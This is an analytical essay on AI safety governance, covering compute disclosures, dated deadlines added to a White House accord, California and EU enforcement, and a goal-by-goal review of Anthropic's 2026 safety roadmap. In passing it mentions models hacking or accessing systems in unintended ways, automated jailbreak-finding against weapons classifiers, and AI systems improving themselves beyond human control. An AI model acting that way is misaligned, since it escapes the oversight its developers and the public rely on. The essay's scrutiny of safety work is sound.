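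In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland, who works with Larsen at the AI Futures Project, wants these disclosures mainly as a first step towards slowing AI development. He argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on them, because a company could otherwise break the limit using compute that nobody was monitoring.

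The disclosures would help people judge safety pledges even without a slowdown. They would also reveal less than full publication, because only the auditor would see the detailed logs, while the public would see broad categories. Rivals might still infer from a sudden jump in research compute that a large training run had begun. Publishing the figures after a few months' delay would reduce that problem, and people could still judge a yearly commitment.

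Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its Risk Reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, which would show demand. They write that Anthropic currently sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### The dates added to the White House Accord

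The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, had judges but no dates. The four layers of control described in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, are:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
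- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others.

About nine weeks later the companies agreed to the dates below, which Stan took from a White House statement. The last column lists what the dates leave open.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
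| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What counts as "minimum" |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the meeting has to happen |

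The wording on the board meeting is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee meets in March could say that it had tried to meet the deadline.

The roadmap is the most important item to watch, because each company will use it to set its own timetable for the controls. A company could meet the December deadline by announcing that its controls will be ready in 2030. But it would have to publish that date, and people could compare it with its rivals' dates.

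Other parts of the accord have no dates. The companies agreed to fix the problems their teams and auditors find, but set no deadline for doing so. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but did not specify how often they would meet or when the standards are due. The accord states only that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Under a strict reading, a single incident would break that promise. A company would more likely argue that it had promised reasonable controls, not a perfect record. The accord has no test for deciding which reading applies. This matters in practice because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before they signed.

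The December dates show that a government can make a vague pledge more specific after companies have signed it. The White House did roughly what the customer in the Rolls-Royce case did, except that it got the companies' agreement instead of imposing the dates. The White House could ask the signatories of the 2023 commitments for dates in the same way.

### Legal consequences for published plans

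California and the European Union have made some published safety plans enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

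The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works less directly. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that sign the safety and security chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework. The code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission can fine a developer that violates the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

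SB 53 and the EU code also set a schedule for reports and specify an official recipient. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover broadly the same content as the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the safety and security reports under the EU code.

Neither system turns every safety pledge into a legal duty. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so a goal that appears only in its voluntary policy may be harder to enforce. A company that is liable for failing to follow its plan also has a reason to write a vague one. The laws help most when a framework already contains a clear duty. They don't specify how much a company must spend on safety research.

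Voluntary pledges can have other legal effects. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a safety practice, a company that skips it could be liable for the resulting harm even if it never promised to follow it. Wildeford also argues that voluntary practice gives lawmakers evidence about which rules are workable, as it did in aviation, though AI may be advancing too quickly for this gradual process.

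### One White House commitment, rewritten

The promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" is the vaguest of the 2023 commitments, so these proposals could improve it the most. Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, could replace it with the following.

| Part | Larkfield's commitment |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Larkfield AI, whose head of safety research controls the staff and compute for this work |
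| What is done | Research on harmful bias, privacy and deception in Larkfield's models, excluding work meant mainly to improve its products |
| How much | At least 8% of research compute in every quarter, at least 30 full-time researchers, and published tests of six new safety methods a year, including those that fail |
| By when | From 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2029, with a public report every six months, the first due on 1 October 2027 |
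| Who judges | An outside auditor with access to compute logs and staff records, who publishes a finding on each requirement with every report |

The numbers are only examples, and a smaller company might choose lower ones. The quarterly minimum prevents Larkfield from leaving all the work until the end, and the staff minimum protects research that needs few chips. The six-method target is a learning goal, which Larkfield can meet even if every method fails.

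Larkfield could still raise its reported figures by running expensive experiments of little value. To discourage this, the auditor could describe a random sample of projects in each report, as Dean and Larsen propose for compute disclosures. The auditor could leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor, as long as it disclosed the omissions in the report.

Larkfield should also publish how much compute and how many researchers it assigned to this work in the year before the pledge, to show whether the promise is too easy. If it was already using 9% of its compute for this work, an 8% minimum would permit a cut.

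The pledge also needs a rule for changing it. Larkfield might have a good reason to move researchers elsewhere, such as a serious security breach, so it could reserve the right to amend or withdraw the pledge with 90 days' public notice. It would still have to publish a final audited report covering the period up to the change. Otherwise it could drop its target without reporting a result, as nearly a third of the companies in the climate study did.

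## What happened to Anthropic's dated safety goals in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining safety levels in advance and began publishing dated safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company described these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promised to grade its own progress openly.

Anthropic initially set eight goals, due between April 2026 and July 2027, and stated how confident it was of meeting several of them. It can change a goal at any time, but it promised to "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it (Anthropic, 2026). It logs each change and archives the old wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). It redacts parts of the public roadmap, but all its full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the whole text.

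The table shows how the February goals stood on 24 November 2026, when the log had no entries later than 19 October.

| Goal | February target date | Test | Revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Begin one to three projects and set goals and timelines for each | April: new dated goals for two projects. May: one deadline moved from 15 May to 30 September | Launched by 2 April. Both projects "broadly achieved" in October |
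| Principles for data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finish an internal report, then publish a new goal or announce that there won't be one | None | Report finished 29 March, no new goal |
| A roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Develop and share "ambitious" policy proposals | None | Declared complete 8 July. Two new policy goals added in October |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Keep the public text current, check training data, run and test alignment assessments | July: new starting point for a 90-day publication limit | Retired 19 October, partly done |
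| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Match or beat all bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | None | Completed 6 October |
| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | None | Open |
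| Leveling up security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements | October: added data-centre and platform security | Open |

Anthropic completed four of the eight goals within eight months. That is a good record, but three of the four only required it to start or write something. The fourth, on red-teaming, required a measured result.

The policy goal shows why it helps to date the work as well as the announcement. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 8 July, a week after the deadline, on the basis of its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic (2026) dated that document June 2026, so the work itself appears to have been on time. The goal included no test for whether the proposals were "ambitious", so that remains a matter of opinion.

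### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic wanted an automated method for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. In February, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would achieve this by January 2027.

Anthropic tested the finished system on eight questions from bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

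Anthropic had published a date and a test, so anyone can see that it finished 87 days early and reported a result that addresses most of what it promised. Anthropic could also have failed, so its success is more informative than finishing a report would have been.

The February goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic may have had no chemical weapons bounty to compare with, but it didn't explain the difference. It had also promised to compare the findings "in aggregate", and beating the best human entry on each question doesn't show whether the system found as many different kinds of jailbreak as hundreds of people did. Anthropic judged that it had, and said it would publish a fuller account. On the evidence so far, Anthropic probably met the goal for biological weapons but hasn't shown that it met the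 goal for chemical weapons.

### The security project that slipped

The moonshot projects explore unusual defences against the best-resourced attackers. The February goal was easy to meet because Anthropic only had to start one project, of almost any kind. By 2 April it had started two and set a deadline for each.

One of the dated goals was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Anthropic planned to finish Phase 1 by 15 May, which meant listing the components it would need and making a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September because it wanted to put the resources into its broader "leveling up" goal, which it thought would do more for safety.

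A job planned for six weeks now had six months. In February, Anthropic had also wanted each project to produce a working answer to its main questions within six months, or by about the start of October. After the change, only the inventory and the estimates were due by then. If the company had said only that it was "exploring" extreme security, nobody outside could have noticed a delay.

Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worth it, because they can't see how much faster the other security work went. Anthropic's promise not to weaken goals that it "simply can't execute" doesn't help much, because a company with too few security engineers can truthfully describe almost any delay as a decision to assign them to other work.

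In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and had gone beyond Phase 1 by building test environments and measuring how much they slowed people down. It hadn't focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". Anthropic seems to have finished the dated phase by its second deadline but left part of the wider project undone, a difference the word "broadly" obscures. On the same day, though, it added the physical security of data centres to the leveling-up goal, due in July 2027.

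The work may also have changed the company's mind. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". An exploratory project can be useful in this way even if it finishes late.

The other moonshot was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs to prove which set of weights produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model. Anthropic built the prototype by the September deadline and now signs all its internal model traffic, which has exposed one harmless fault. It also renamed the work "inference verification" because it thought the old name implied too narrow an approach. The original description included the word "provably", so the new name could cover a weaker guarantee. Outside researchers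 may be able to assess the method, as Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a public post about its progress.

In May, the top of the goal on Anthropic's roadmap page gave the trial's deadline as 15 September, and in late July Anthropic changed it to 30 September (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained that the earlier date was a typo. The change log on the same page supports this, because its 5 May entry already gave 30 September. Without the log, the change could have looked like a second, quieter extension.

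### The data-retention report

Anthropic promises some customers that it won't keep their data, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. It finished its internal report on this problem three days early. It then decided, also on time, not to set a new goal.

Whether this kept the promise depends on which part of the goal one reads. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that it would complete the analysis "and set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details, it allowed itself to announce that it would not set new goals. The details should probably take precedence because they are more specific and Anthropic published them with the summary. Still, someone who read only the summary would have expected a new goal.

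Observers can use the date to confirm that Anthropic gave an answer on time, but they can't judge the report's quality because only the company has seen it. Anthropic's reason for setting no goal is also hard to test. It had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought its internal processes would put enough pressure on the people involved. That may be true, but Anthropic created the roadmap because public goals add pressure, and it could give the same reason for dropping the date from any project it had already started. It promised to publish its thinking on data retention but gave no date.

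### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. By 1 October 2026, the company aimed to keep the constitution up to date, check a representative sample of its training data against it, and assess whether Claude followed it. Anthropic also planned to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

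Anthropic changed one part of the goal in July. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If Anthropic revised the Constitution internally in mid-July and deployed a model trained on it in mid-November, it would have to publish the revision by mid-October on a plain reading of the February wording, but by mid-February under the July wording. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The archive contains both versions for comparison.

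Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. The company had kept the Constitution current and included interpretability evidence in its recent assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routinely checking the training data because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

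Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but Anthropic had designed this one to look for serious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect. Finding none might mean that the data was fine or that Claude couldn't detect its problems.

The word "retired" doesn't show whether Anthropic had met the goal. In the February text, Anthropic said it hadn't done all the red-teaming it had planned by the date it had set. It seems fairest to say that it partly missed the goal. Anthropic never specified how much red-teaming would count as "thorough", so that remains its own judgement.

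Observers can also compare Anthropic's stated confidence with its results. Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and only moderately confident about those that did. It later reported more success with interpretability than with red-teaming. One goal is far too little evidence that its forecasts are unreliable, but a few years of these statements could be enough.

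The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that its roadmaps would describe concrete plans for alignment, security, safeguards and policy. Anthropic kept the 90-day rule for the Constitution. It also said it would think about which goals work best for alignment and publish more about this "in the future", which is another open-ended pledge.

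### Who checks the grades

The July policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". The February report already had a section on roadmap progress. Anthropic published another report in August, so the next one should appear by about February 2027. Readers can then see whether the company lists the alignment goal as a failure or only as a change.

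The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company maintained a roadmap and reported on it without having to decide whether the red-teaming of its alignment arguments was thorough enough.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented there, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. Nothing suggests that the miscount was deliberate, but it took an outside reviewer to find it.

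Anthropic has also corrected one of its own risk assessments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, after discovering the missing filters, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It acknowledged that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. The correction is a good sign for the company's honesty, but it suggests that its initial risk assessments may be unreliable.

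In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. The disclosure made the company look honest, and it was much less likely to miss the longer limit.

METR has since reviewed part of the August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. A similar review of the roadmap would help most with words such as "broadly" and "thoroughly", which outsiders can't check from a public summary.

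### Goals in place of commitments

Anthropic chose "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets for several reasons. It credited its old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, and it wanted the roadmap to have the same effect on departments with competing priorities. But it thought that some requirements at higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

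Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but they came to see the roadmap as valuable. They argue that concrete near-term goals help outsiders judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic and how much progress it has made. Their main reservation about the new reporting is that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework".

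Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection, that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks publishing aspirations is fine only alongside firm promises. In his view, the old safety levels were valuable because they forced Anthropic to either take expensive measures or admit that it hadn't. He also thinks the planned measures don't address the main danger of automated AI research, which is that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves beyond human control.

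The first eight months support Williams and Freund's view that the roadmap makes progress easier to judge. Readers can use Anthropic's own pages to identify a four-month delay, a narrower test and an unfinished alignment goal. They could learn much less about OpenAI's 20% pledge without talking to OpenAI employees. But the record also supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic partly missed its only alignment goal and then removed it, and its policy did not require it to hold back a model as a result.

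Anthropic's goals and commitments overlap more than either the company or its critics suggest. Its policy lists several of the roadmap's projects, including internal monitoring and alignment assessments, under "We will" for once AI can largely automate AI research. The list still included systematic alignment assessments in July. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly reach that point as soon as early 2027. If it does, people can judge the unfinished work against that pledge as well as the roadmap date.

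Anthropic can also act without having promised to. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. But because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, outsiders had no agreed standard for when a pause was due.

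Mowshowitz has since admitted, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), that he was wrong to be sceptical of the company's Risk Reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. This doesn't answer his objection about commitments, since a company can disclose risks and still take them.

### The next deadlines

Four goals fall due between 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027. Automated attack investigations and "eyes on everything", both due on 1 January, will be harder to meet than most of the goals Anthropic has completed so far because they require working systems. If the company reports that it has "broadly achieved" them, it will be worth checking which parts it left out.

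The other two are the policy goals that Anthropic added in October. By 15 December it aims to publish a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal should cover who funds the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so readers can check for all three. By 15 January the company will either publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it isn't doing so, which means it can miss this goal only by doing neither.

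Amodei (2026) has already outlined possible legislation on both subjects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If Anthropic counts his essay towards either goal, readers can use the October wording to judge whether the essay is detailed enough.

### Roadmaps at other companies

Anthropic hoped that other developers would publish similar goals. Williams and Freund shared that hope in March 2026, which suggests that such a roadmap was not yet normal practice. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

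It is less certain what OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since then. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher is a capability goal, not a safety goal. But OpenAI and Google must both announce safety roadmaps under the White House accord by the end of December. Those documents should show whether either company will set dates as specific as Anthropic's, and whether it will keep old versions public when the dates change.
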